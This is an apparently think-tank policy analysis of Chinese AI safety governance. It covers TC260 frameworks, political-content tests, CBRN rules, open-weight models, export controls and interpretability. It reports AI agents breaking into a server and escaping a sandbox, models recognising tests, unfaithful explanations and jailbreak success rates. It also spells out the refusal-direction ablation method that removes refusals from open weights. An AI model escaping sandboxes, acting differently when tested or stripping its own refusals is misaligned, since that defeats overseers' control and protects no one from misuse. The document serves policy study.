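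These officials are mostly talking about something narrower than CAICT was. An agent that breaks into a server to finish its task has temporarily escaped human control, but it need not be self-aware or generally intelligent to do so. By CAICT's criteria, that kind of failure should now rank higher because developers report that it has happened. The remote scenario of machines taking power from people could stay where it was. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda even before Mythos appeared, but officials had not decided what they thought about it.

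### Political content and frontier risk

Critics say that "safety" in the standards regulators enforce largely means control of political content, whatever the framework contains. The test questions support this view. In February 2024 TC260 required developers to keep, in addition to the general bank of 2,000 questions, at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The second group had to cover subjects such as China's political system, ethnic groups, history and revolutionary martyrs. A model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and no more than 5 per cent of the second. A chatbot therefore had to discuss China in acceptable terms and could not pass by declining to discuss it. TC260 set no comparable score for dangerous abilities.

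CAICT largely agrees with the critics' description. Its November 2025 report says foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. Sheehan and Singer likewise see control of politically sensitive content as the main force behind China's binding AI rules, and don't expect that to change. Even version 3.0 keeps these concerns. OhmyNews reports that the framework covers cognitive warfare, illegal information that threatens the state's ideological security, and "information cocoons", in which users see only what suits them.

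Frontier risks have gained space in each new edition of the framework. They appeared as extreme scenarios in version 1.0 and were given a principle and an appendix in 2.0. In 3.0, the appendix on agents alone takes up about nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages. State-linked testers have also started to measure abilities unrelated to politics. In 2025, CAICT assessed 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and rated nine as medium risk and two as high. In tests where people without expertise asked for code in ordinary language, they obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. However, CAICT is a think tank, and a bad rating from it does not by itself keep a model off the market.

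The growth is real, but most of it is in non-binding documents. The critics are right about the tests that decide whether a chatbot can launch in China. Their case would be weaker if the mandatory standard on agents set a pass mark for staying under human control, as the 2024 requirements did for political answers.

### Compared with the European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models that apply regardless of how the models are used. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, including with simulated attacks, reduce any systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and intrusion. The Act as adopted in 2024 allows the European Commission to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15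 million, whichever is higher, from August 2026. TC260 recommends many similar precautions, but its framework is not legally binding.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary and resembles TC260's framework in form. Unlike that framework, the Code helps companies show that they meet legal duties. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its safety practices align with the Code and with a Californian law.

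China is also stricter than the EU in that the CAC reviews public AI services before launch and can inspect their training data and algorithms. The EU does not require approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. But the Chinese checks apply when a company offers a service to the public. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that version 3.0 asks developers to validate safety during training but gives no independent evaluator an enforceable right of access to that training.

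Chinese law also gives the government no special power to halt a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led the drafting of one of the proposed AI laws, wants to let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk systems, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. He accepts that Chinese lawyers do not yet agree on the need for a general AI law.

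The difference matters in practice for open-weight models. The EU's systemic-risk duties apply to models above the computing threshold even if the developer gives them away. In China, Zhao says, publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public, so open-weight models, the country's best-known kind, could reach users worldwide without the checks required of a Chinese chatbot.

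## Limits on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse

Chinese officials and state-linked experts have warned since 2024 that AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. But no Chinese rule requires developers to measure that danger before releasing a model. The leading American companies measure it under policies they wrote themselves, and the European Union expects developers to follow a similar procedure. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because a developer who discovers a danger after release cannot recall the model.

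### What Chinese texts ask for

TC260 addressed weapons risks in the first edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2024. Geopolitechs lists access to nuclear or biochemical weapon knowledge among that edition's application risks, along with flawed chips and deepfakes. TC260 recommended that developers keep sensitive data on missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of their training sets. It also recommended that providers remove functions that people might abuse, stop systems from working outside their preset scope, and improve how they trace customers' end use.

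Dangerous information is hard to filter out of training data. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, points out that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make a vaccine. Deleting it makes the model less useful for medicine, and a model that can search the web may find it anyway.

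The CICIR essay of December 2024 called for preventing misuse in CBRN fields but did not specify who should do this or how. TC260 expanded its own treatment of the subject in September 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment analysis, version 2.0 discusses catastrophic risks in more depth, including loss of control over knowledge of CBRN weapons. Version 2.0 also says separately that AI will create new problems of scientific ethics in biology and genetics as biological information becomes easier to obtain. A year later, a regulator publicly repeated the point about ethics but did not mention the weapons.

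On 27 November 2025 the State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control, which says that risks from the convergence of AI and dual-use chemicals, meaning chemicals with both civilian and military uses, are "increasingly prominent". Concordia AI believes this was the first policy document issued directly by the central government to highlight that danger. The sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues don't mention AI. The focus on chemicals may simply be because China wanted to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that it had just co-hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The white paper calls on governments to "mitigate proliferation risks" from AI through consensus, but it doesn't set out any actions for developers.

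In the same month, about 40 Chinese and foreign specialists went further in a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. They proposed that countries jointly restrict the use of AI in sensitive CBRN and missile fields, and agree on emergency procedures that could include halting a model's deployment. Concordia AI thinks the report could influence the CAC, but notes that the conference's official summaries barely mentioned AI. CAICT's long safety report, also from that November, does not discuss CBRN risks, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had earlier publicly stressed their importance.

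According to Concordia AI, Zhang Yaqin, a Tsinghua University professor and prominent voice in Chinese AI policy, said in a December 2025 lecture that the threat of CBRN misuse had already risen from "low" to "medium". He is one of few Chinese experts to have rated the threat.

On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong of the CAC warned that AI was making ethically sensitive research easier to take up, and that more breaches of research ethics could follow. Wang gave biology and genetics as examples. *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*, in Global Times, reports the warning in words close to those TC260 used in 2025. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, announced the speech under a headline about "AIxBio risks", a term that foreign specialists associate with pandemics and weapons. Wang may have had those in mind too. But in China a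 warning about ethics in genetics also brings to mind the gene-edited babies of 2018, and a regulator worried about research ethics would inspect laboratories before testing chatbots.

| Text | Who should act | What they should do | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 framework, from September 2024 | Developers and providers, voluntarily | Filter training data, limit functions, trace end use | None specific to weapons |
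| CICIR essay, December 2024 | The state, with no ministry named | Prevent misuse in CBRN fields | None |
| Arms-control white paper, November 2025 | Governments, by consensus | Reduce proliferation risks from AI | None |
| CAC official's warning, September 2026 | Nobody in particular | The official describes a risk and assigns no task | None |

### Western thresholds

Western practice differs most in the last column. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer sets in advance. The developer measures what a model can do and has to add safeguards if the model has reached that level.

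The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) recommends setting a limit by starting with a broad kind of catastrophe, narrowing it to specific outcomes and looking for the points where a model would be useful to an attacker. In principle a company could then limit the risk itself, defined as the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) says such limits measure the right thing but are difficult to apply reliably, since nobody can estimate the numbers well. Most companies instead use "non-expert uplift", where uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. A model crosses the limit when it gives untrained people the specialised knowledge and troubleshooting help they would otherwise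 need from an expert.

The concern is that AI could make chemical attacks easier for groups like Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people by releasing sarin on Tokyo commuter trains in 1995. Several specialists mentioned that attack to The Irish Times for this reason.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), Anthropic assessed models in three stages as of November 2025: preliminary testing, a comprehensive evaluation and a decision about the model's capability. A fourfold increase in effective training compute was one sign that a model needed the comprehensive evaluation. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. In February 2026 Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, which weakens the last step of the mechanism at the company best known for it.

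According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), OpenAI formally tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, including a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the analysis. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels for biology and chemistry. A model is "High" if it could meaningfully help novices create known threats, and OpenAI then needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model is "Critical" if it could help create dangerous new threats, and safeguards must then be in place during development as well.

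According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Google DeepMind also recommends a security level for each misuse threshold, using a scale developed by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The more dangerous a model is, the better the company should guard its weights, because a thief could run a stolen copy without safeguards.

The safeguards are fairly similar. All three companies monitor accounts, use software that detects and blocks suspicious questions, and vet researchers through trusted-access programmes before giving them the more sensitive capabilities.

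The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, follows the same order. It lists CBRN risk as one of four systemic risks that companies signing the chapter must always assess, along with loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Companies define measurable risk tiers based mainly on capabilities, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and report to the European Commission's AI Office by the time they put the model on the market. The code doesn't set the biology threshold, so two companies could set different ones. METR (2025), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, has put a safety framework in the public domain for others to copy. The framework covers these steps and adds standards for who is qualified to run the tests, provisions for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release.

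Outside Europe, companies mostly set their own thresholds, run their own tests and judge the results. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's framework does not describe its specific methods or list its risk scenarios, and found no public safety framework for three of the companies it assessed. Even so, a published threshold lets outsiders point to a result and ask why the company released the model.

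### One model under three regimes

Suppose a developer finds that its new large general-purpose model helps people with no background in biology troubleshoot laboratory work on a dangerous pathogen far better than a search engine does. The model is also good at everything else, and competitors are about to release theirs.

At an American company with a framework like OpenAI's, the result would probably cross the novice threshold. The safety group would review the result, engineers would add filters and account monitoring, and the company would restrict some biology functions to vetted users. It could then release the model as a hosted service. Managers could also decide that the test overstated the risk, and outsiders would have trouble proving them wrong.

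In the EU, the developer would compare the result with its own risk tier and explain to the AI Office why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. The company would still make the first judgement, but the Commission can now question it and impose fines. A developer that had not signed the code would have to show another way that it complied with the AI Act.

In China the developer might never learn about the problem, because no rule requires the test. To offer the model as a public chatbot, it would register with the CAC and submit a safety self-assessment, which focuses on the 31 listed content risks. A model that handled the political questions correctly could pass even if it also gave very good advice on pathogens. If the developer had followed TC260's framework, it would have filtered the training data and limited the model's functions, which might have prevented the result. But neither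 the framework nor the law specifies what a Chinese company should do once it has such a result.

A Chinese company would not necessarily go ahead, because China has criminal laws on dangerous pathogens and a regulator that can refuse a registration. Officials alarmed by a company would also contact it without waiting for a statute. But the American and European procedures specify a decision beforehand, while the Chinese one depends on somebody raising the alarm.

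### Tests of Chinese models

Chinese testing of dangerous capabilities has grown quickly, mostly outside government. In November 2025, Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, it tests models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Its main advantage over companies' own reports is that it runs the same tests on every model and repeats them over time.

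In May 2026 AI Safety in China reported that results from Concordia AI's platform showed safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that the platform's risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The two reports don't necessarily conflict, because safeguards and capabilities can rise together. However, Concordia AI had released version 2.0 of the platform only weeks before the August report, so some of the increase may come from changes in the tests. The risk indices also don't measure the probability of an attack.

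In November 2026 Concordia AI published the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, which DeepSeek had commissioned. According to the report, Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings, and the two had agreed beforehand on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. These are good terms for an outside evaluation, but DeepSeek still decided to be evaluated and chose its evaluator, so the arrangement provides no information about developers that prefer not to be evaluated. "Systemic risk" is the EU's legal term, which suggests that European rules may be shaping what Chinese developers pay for.

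The state's main tester has moved more slowly. CAICT released its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 on 10 February 2026, and Concordia AI calls it the most comprehensive overhaul since the benchmark began in 2024. A new frontier safety category covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains. But CAICT's published results are anonymous and cover much less. In 2025 they covered only hallucinations and coding models. The first results of 2026 were on agents that run on users' own devices, and many of these agents failed to refuse unsafe tasks reliably. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year left out much of the new category. It has not yet published a biology score from the benchmark.

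CAICT can provide detailed results when it chooses to, as its 2025 tests of 15 coding models show. When testers asked for attack code in ordinary language, 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. Models turned down fewer than 40 per cent of the more sophisticated prompt attacks, and they resisted requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes 53.7 per cent of the time, Concordia AI reports. If CAICT ran a comparable study of biology and published even the summary figures, outsiders would know much more than they do now.

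In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. The American models in the comparison answered 8 per cent. This is strong evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak at the time, but several generations of models have appeared since. The figure also does not measure how much the model would help someone cause harm, because its answers to dangerous questions may be poor.

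More recent tests still find a gap in safety. SaferAI, a European non-profit, evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes as only months behind the best American systems in capability but far behind in safety. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox (an isolated test environment) at the UK AI Security Institute, according to NDTV's *Explained*. That incident is more about control of AI systems than about weapons, and American models had done similar things.

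Colville finds in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese developers withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policies. Companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai once kept a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then removed it and said that future findings would go through state databases. There are sensible reasons not to publish software flaws or biology results, but nobody can check a company's claims unless someone outside it sees the results.

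When Tencent released its Hy4 model, it said that the model's biology capability was well below the company's own high-risk threshold, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo*, a Vietnamese news report. At least one large Chinese developer therefore uses a biology capability threshold that no law requires. Tencent also removed data on exploiting software flaws from Hy4's training, a kind of filtering that TC260 recommends. A few days later, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, said that models would soon be capable enough in biology to do harm. He added that any company releasing open models, Chinese or not, needed to take this seriously.

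### Why open release is different

A company that runs a model on its own servers can vet users, block questions before they reach the model, check answers, close accounts and fix weaknesses overnight. These protections don't come with the weights when somebody downloads them. The only one left is the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, and users can remove that by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on their own examples. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a comparison of rules in the EU, the United States, China and Britain, concludes that current governance is not equipped for models that developers can't recall.

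Open release also undercuts the Western mechanism. Google DeepMind's framework and the EU code both call for developers of dangerous models to protect the weights against theft, which is pointless once the weights are public. A threshold can still work for open models, but only if the developer tests before release and is willing to withhold the weights.

Xiao Xi, an international relations scholar at Jilin University, has warned that fine-tuned models with their safety training removed make it easier to obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological materials. She notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has no legally binding means of verification, and wants stronger cooperation through the United Nations. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, are less worried about present models and argue that open-source AI doesn't urgently need regulation yet. But they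 say this could change quickly if capabilities improve sharply, and that China has no adequate way to assess open models or track their spread.

Liao and Zhang propose a permanent Open Source AI Risk Assessment Center and a three-tier classification of models. The lowest tier is for models with low capability or restricted distribution, the middle tier for dual-use models whose spread the authorities can still control, and the highest for very capable models that would be a serious threat if used maliciously. This is closer to a Western threshold than anything in the official texts, because a model's treatment depends partly on its capabilities. The Jamestown Foundation's *beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* reports signs that the government may introduce "tiered governance" (分级管理) for open-weight models, though it has not yet done so.

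Open release also has large benefits for China. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* lists goodwill abroad, customers for Chinese cloud services, and investment and talent for start-ups. It also suits companies that lack the chips to serve many users while training new models. Cheap Chinese models put pressure on expensive American competitors, which may appeal to leaders in Beijing who resent chip controls. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Moonshot had released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the day before the speech. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, contrasts Xi's remark with his call for monitoring and early warning in the same speech, and suggests that China may eventually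 need to limit open release.

Staged release is one possible compromise. A developer first offers a model as a hosted service or to selected users, watches how it is used, and publishes the weights later or not at all. AI Safety in China reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September 2026. Staged release gives testers time and lets defenders repair flaws before everyone has the model. It works better for cyber risks than for biological ones because a company can fix a software flaw within weeks, while a vaccine takes far longer and has to be given to many people.

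Another approach is to make the weights themselves safer. Concordia AI reports that Chinese researchers have published work on safer protein models, defences against malicious fine-tuning and making models "unlearn" harmful data. If unlearning survived further training, much of the argument against open release would no longer apply. But a determined user could still try to put the knowledge back, and a developer would need to be confident that this was impractical before relying on unlearning.

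### The October 2026 export controls

The Chinese state moved towards controlling open models on 16 October 2026, using trade law rather than safety law. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them AI technologies, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson said the government wanted to "prevent misuse and abuse" and "ensure that AI remains under human control".

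The licensing rules would apply to a model's core technology, including its weights and source code, if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on some recognised measure, such as performance, usage or safety. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no released Chinese model above the computing threshold. The largest training run had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of that threshold but twice the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, exceeded the parameter threshold. The top-ten condition is vague enough to cover almost any successful model.

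| Treatment in the draft | Main AI examples |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Systems very good at writing and running malicious code, escaping sandboxes or copying themselves; models trained on "core data"; frontier agents for military and other highly sensitive uses |
| Export licence | Core technology of frontier models; models trained on "important data"; tools that find software flaws; AI chip designs |
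| Automatic licence | Open-source release of restricted technology; some deployment on a Chinese provider's own servers abroad |
| No licence | Technology already public; access through websites, apps and programming interfaces |

Unlike the safety texts, the first row contains a capability threshold that would have legal force if the ministries adopted it. According to Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, each entry lists technical benchmarks, and the cyber entry depends on how often a system succeeds at dangerous tasks. None of the AI entries that Colville and ChinaTalk describe uses help with biological or chemical weapons as a criterion. The hypothetical model from earlier would need a licence if it had two trillion parameters, regardless of its capability in biology.

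The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) explains that another part of the ministries' draft would prohibit the export of specified technology for genetically modifying pathogens and for certain gain-of-function work, which gives an organism new properties. The drafters may not have considered whether a company would break the same rule by publishing an AI model that could explain such a technique.

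How much the controls would restrict open release depends on how the automatic licences work in practice. China has never used them for technology exports, so it is unclear whether they would be the formality that the ministry's phrase, "immediate reporting and export", suggests. Colville notes that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. He expects the ministries to monitor open releases more than obstruct them, while gaining the power to delay or block one later. AI Safety in China likewise headlined its October analysis "not the end of open weight". Because the rules exempt technology that is already public, ChinaTalk sees an incentive for companies to publish large models before the rules are final.

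Since 16 October, exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, and transfers already under way must also be registered. The duty also covers foreign takeovers of companies that own the technologies. ChinaTalk traces that provision to Meta's attempt to buy Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Chinese authorities had that deal reversed. The comment period on the draft ended on 15 November. Two days later, the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the licensing rules as proposals and warned companies not to confuse them with the registration duty, which is already in force.

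Preventing misuse is therefore only one motive, and probably not the strongest. The catalogue has mainly protected technologies in which China has an advantage, such as rare-earth processing, and the new draft also covers solar panels. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi said that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security". A ministry that wants to keep valuable technology at home would restrict an advanced model even if it were harmless, but might license a mediocre one that could help someone make a biological weapon. A ministry that wants to keep dangerous technology from terrorists would do the reverse, though its rules might look similar.

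### The American charge and the Chinese reply

Many in Washington regard Chinese open-weight models as a security threat in themselves. *Red Lines* (2026), also from the Center for a New American Security, calls advanced Chinese AI systems a "serious and growing threat" and counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight models. In the defence bill of December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days, and seven senators compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, according to Lawfare. Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* reports that the United States is threatening sanctions against Chinese AI companies and that Beijing has vowed to retaliate.

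These complaints combine fears that Chinese models might pass data to Beijing, that American companies will come to depend on them, and that terrorists will use them. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, replies to the first that the risk depends on who owns and operates the server, so an American company can keep its data from Beijing by running a Chinese model on its own machines. This is a good answer about data, but a terrorist would also want a private machine to run a model with its safeguards removed. That risk applies to any capable open-weight model, including American ones.

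Hosted models can also be misused. The Irish Times reports that University of Cambridge research published in July 2026 found that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, in some cases to design explosive devices. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that develops tests in virology, told the newspaper that a serious incident involving AI and biology could happen within a year. If he is right, the first such incident could as easily involve a leading closed model as an open one, because the most capable models are still mostly closed.

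Chinese officials deny that their country's models are the danger. In her September speech Wang Lihong accused some countries of producing "misleading test reports" to discredit the technology of others. Asked whether Chinese AI threatened the United States, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" made cooperation harder, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*. The party-run *Global Times* called a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to contain Chinese AI an "unrealistic delusion". Anthropic does have the commercial interest that Chinese critics see in such warnings, since it competes with the companies it warns about.

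Wang's complaint would be more convincing if Chinese testers published their own figures. CAICT's results for coding models support the American finding that safeguards on Chinese open models were weak, and CAICT has no reason to discredit those models.

China's better argument is that open models help defenders. NDTV reports that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse a July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. The case supports open access in cybersecurity, where a defender with a good model can find and fix a vulnerability the same day. Open models may also help medical researchers, but they cannot build immunity across a population that quickly.

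## Proposals on interpretability

Since 2023 Chinese officials and state-linked experts have repeatedly asked developers to make AI more explainable, and the CICIR essay of December 2024 presented this as a matter of national security. Developers can't yet fully comply, because nobody knows in detail how a large model reaches its decisions. The main Chinese documents do not name a method for explaining those decisions or a standard for the explanations. Western governments have not set such a standard for frontier models either.

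### What testing leaves open

The party wants AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", and some agency eventually has to decide whether a given system meets that standard. Inspectors can test the power-company agent that switches lines by itself, for example, by putting it through simulated faults. If it handles 3,000 randomly chosen cases without an error, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than about one in 1,000 cases of that kind. Such testing is useful for ordinary faults but little help against a back door, a hidden instruction that stays dormant until a rare signal appears, because the test cases will almost certainly not contain the signal.

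The calculation also assumes that the agent will behave on the real grid as it did in the test. But TC260 noted in version 3.0 of its framework that some models recognise when they are being tested, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that this has become more common. CAICT wrote in January 2026 that AI safety is harder to test than traditional cybersecurity and that defences are still at an exploratory stage.

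An agency that cannot explain an AI agent's decisions can certify only that the agent has behaved well so far. If inspectors could examine how the agent reaches a decision, they might find a back door without triggering it first. This would also help them after an accident. TC260 warned in 2024 that the "black-box or grey-box" workings of deep learning make it hard to correct an anomaly quickly or trace it to whoever is accountable.

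### Two demands in one Chinese term

The Chinese term *kejieshixing* (可解释性) can mean either explainability or interpretability, and translators are inconsistent. TC260's English text uses "explainability". Zhang Runchi, Yue Zhonggang and colleagues (2026) used "interpretability" in the English title of an article on financial regulation. Concordia AI's summary of the CICIR essay uses "explainability" for the risk and "interpretability" for the remedy. The English word therefore doesn't reliably show what a Chinese author wants, and it is safer to check who has to explain what to whom.

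In finance, explainability means that a bank can tell an applicant why it refused a loan and show its supervisor that the reason is lawful. This is easy with a simple scoring formula, but with a complex model the bank may need extra software to estimate which facts about the applicant counted most. Zhang Runchi and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complicated algorithms, hidden bias in data, and a mismatch between what modellers optimise and what supervisors want explained. They add that an explanation can stop being valid when the bank updates its model.

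In *Managing explanations*, a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) suggest that financial supervisors could accept a less explainable model that performs better, provided the bank has adequate safeguards. Where a model helps determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could limit it to certain kinds of lending or set a minimum for its results.

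Interpretability research matters in its own right because an explanation can be convincing and still be false. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes models whose explanations attributed an answer to logical argument when the models had used a hint, such as the correct option in a multiple-choice test always being "B". Those models would satisfy a rule that required only a written reason. Detecting the false explanations requires comparing the stated reason with what the model actually did.

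### Finding the direction for refusal

One well-known interpretability method shows how a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and revises them layer by layer. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), looked for a direction in that space along which refused and accepted requests differ. They worked with 13 open-weight chat models, including the Chinese Qwen and Yi families. The method has five steps:

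1. Collect a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones.
2. Run the model on both sets and record its activations at one layer, just before it starts to answer. Average them within each set, and call the averages *h* (harmful) and *s* (safe).
3. Subtract one from the other to get the candidate direction, *r* = *h* − *s*, and scale it to length one, written *r̂*. Repeat this at other layers and keep the candidate that works best on requests the researchers held back.
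4. Remove the direction from every activation *x* while the model runs, replacing *x* with *x* − (*r̂*·*x*)*r̂*. See whether the model stops refusing harmful requests.
5. Add *r* to the activations for harmless requests instead, and see whether the model starts refusing them.

In a simplified example with two dimensions, if *h* is (4, 1) and *s* is (1, 1), then *r* is (3, 0) and *r̂* is (1, 0). A new request with the activation (3.5, 2) scores 3.5 along this direction, much closer to the harmful average of 4 than to the safe average of 1. Step 4 changes the activation to (0, 2), which removes the signal that separated the two groups.

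The last two steps show that the direction helps to cause refusal. In the models Arditi and colleagues studied, removing the direction largely stopped them from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. An engineer could use the score as an alarm that needs little computation and goes off before the model writes anything.

However, the result would not justify certifying a model as safe. It does not show that the model recognises every dangerous request, since an attacker may find wording that leaves the score low. It also does not show whether the model has a hidden goal, because refusing a user and pursuing a goal are different behaviours. The result applies to one version of one model, so engineers would have to repeat the work after retraining.

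Attackers can also use the method. Anyone who has downloaded a model can build step 4 permanently into the weights and get a copy that rarely refuses, without further training. Whoever runs the experiment also decides what counts as harmful in step 1. The mathematics would be the same whether a Chinese developer filled the first set with questions about pathogens or with the political questions that the CAC expects a chatbot to refuse.

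### What Chinese documents ask for

| Document | Request | Method or test | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Developers should make AI more explainable and predictable | None | None |
| TC260 framework 1.0, September 2024 | Developers should constantly improve explainability | None | None |
| CICIR essay, December 2024 | Enhance interpretability | None in Concordia AI's summary | None in the summary |
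| Industry ministry committee's draft guide, March 2025 | Write standards on interpretability, among other subjects | Left to the standards | Two to three years |
| Measurement guidelines, 2026 | Research ways to monitor and characterise AI systems' internal states | A general approach, with no named technique | None reported |

TC260's proposal is the most demanding. It calls for clear explanations of an AI system's internal structure, reasoning and output, "accurately reflecting the process by which AI systems produce outcomes". This covers both meanings of the term, and no laboratory can provide such explanations for a large model. But the framework only says that explainability "should be constantly improved", so a company could comply by making a little progress each year. A World Internet Conference report also lists insufficient explainability as a hazard, alongside weak robustness.

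The only timetable comes from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2025) reports that the ministry's AI standards committee, the first such committee it has set up, writes and revises standards for AI-related industries. On 27 March 2025 the committee released a draft guide whose planned standards include interpretability, risk classification and the safety of agents. Concordia AI reports that the committee intended to finish in two to three years, in 2027 or 2028.

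MIIT's *2025年第三批行业标准制修订计划* (2025) ("Third batch of industry standards to be written or revised in 2025"), a draft from the same month, lists 46 AI standards, all recommended rather than mandatory and each due within 12 months. Ten concern the steel industry and others cover digital humans and customer-service models, but no title mentions explainability or interpretability. Later batches may include standards on these topics, but the list suggests that the drafters expected other standards to be useful sooner.

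TC260's draft standards system of January 2025 covers the security of models and algorithms (SESEC, 2025). Concordia AI says the plan includes future standards on loss of control, alignment and safety guardrails, but does not mention interpretability.

The 2026 measurement guidelines come closer than the other documents to proposing research on a model's internals. China's market regulator and economic planning commission issued them to improve metrology, the science of measurement, for AI. According to the news site Huanqiu, the guidelines address "black box" algorithms and poor explainability by calling for work on monitoring and characterising the internal states of AI systems, to make performance measurable, comparable and traceable. "Internal states" could mean activations like those in the refusal experiment, or more ordinary things such as a running system's memory use and error logs.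 If it means activations, a metrology institute would be a sensible place for the work, because two laboratories that examine the same model should get the same result.

China has a binding rule on explainability in the narrower sense. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people ask for an explanation when an automated decision significantly affects them. A company can comply without any research on a model's activations.

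Chinese drafters looking for methods could start with ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international document published in 2025 that describes approaches to explainability and the objectives each one suits. INCITS (2026), an American standards body, has adopted it unchanged. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), written with the CAC and two other bodies, sets a target for China to help write at least 20 international AI standards by 2026.

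### Chinese research

Chinese laboratories have been more specific than Chinese regulators. Concordia AI picked out three papers from early 2025 in which researchers looked inside models to study or improve safety.

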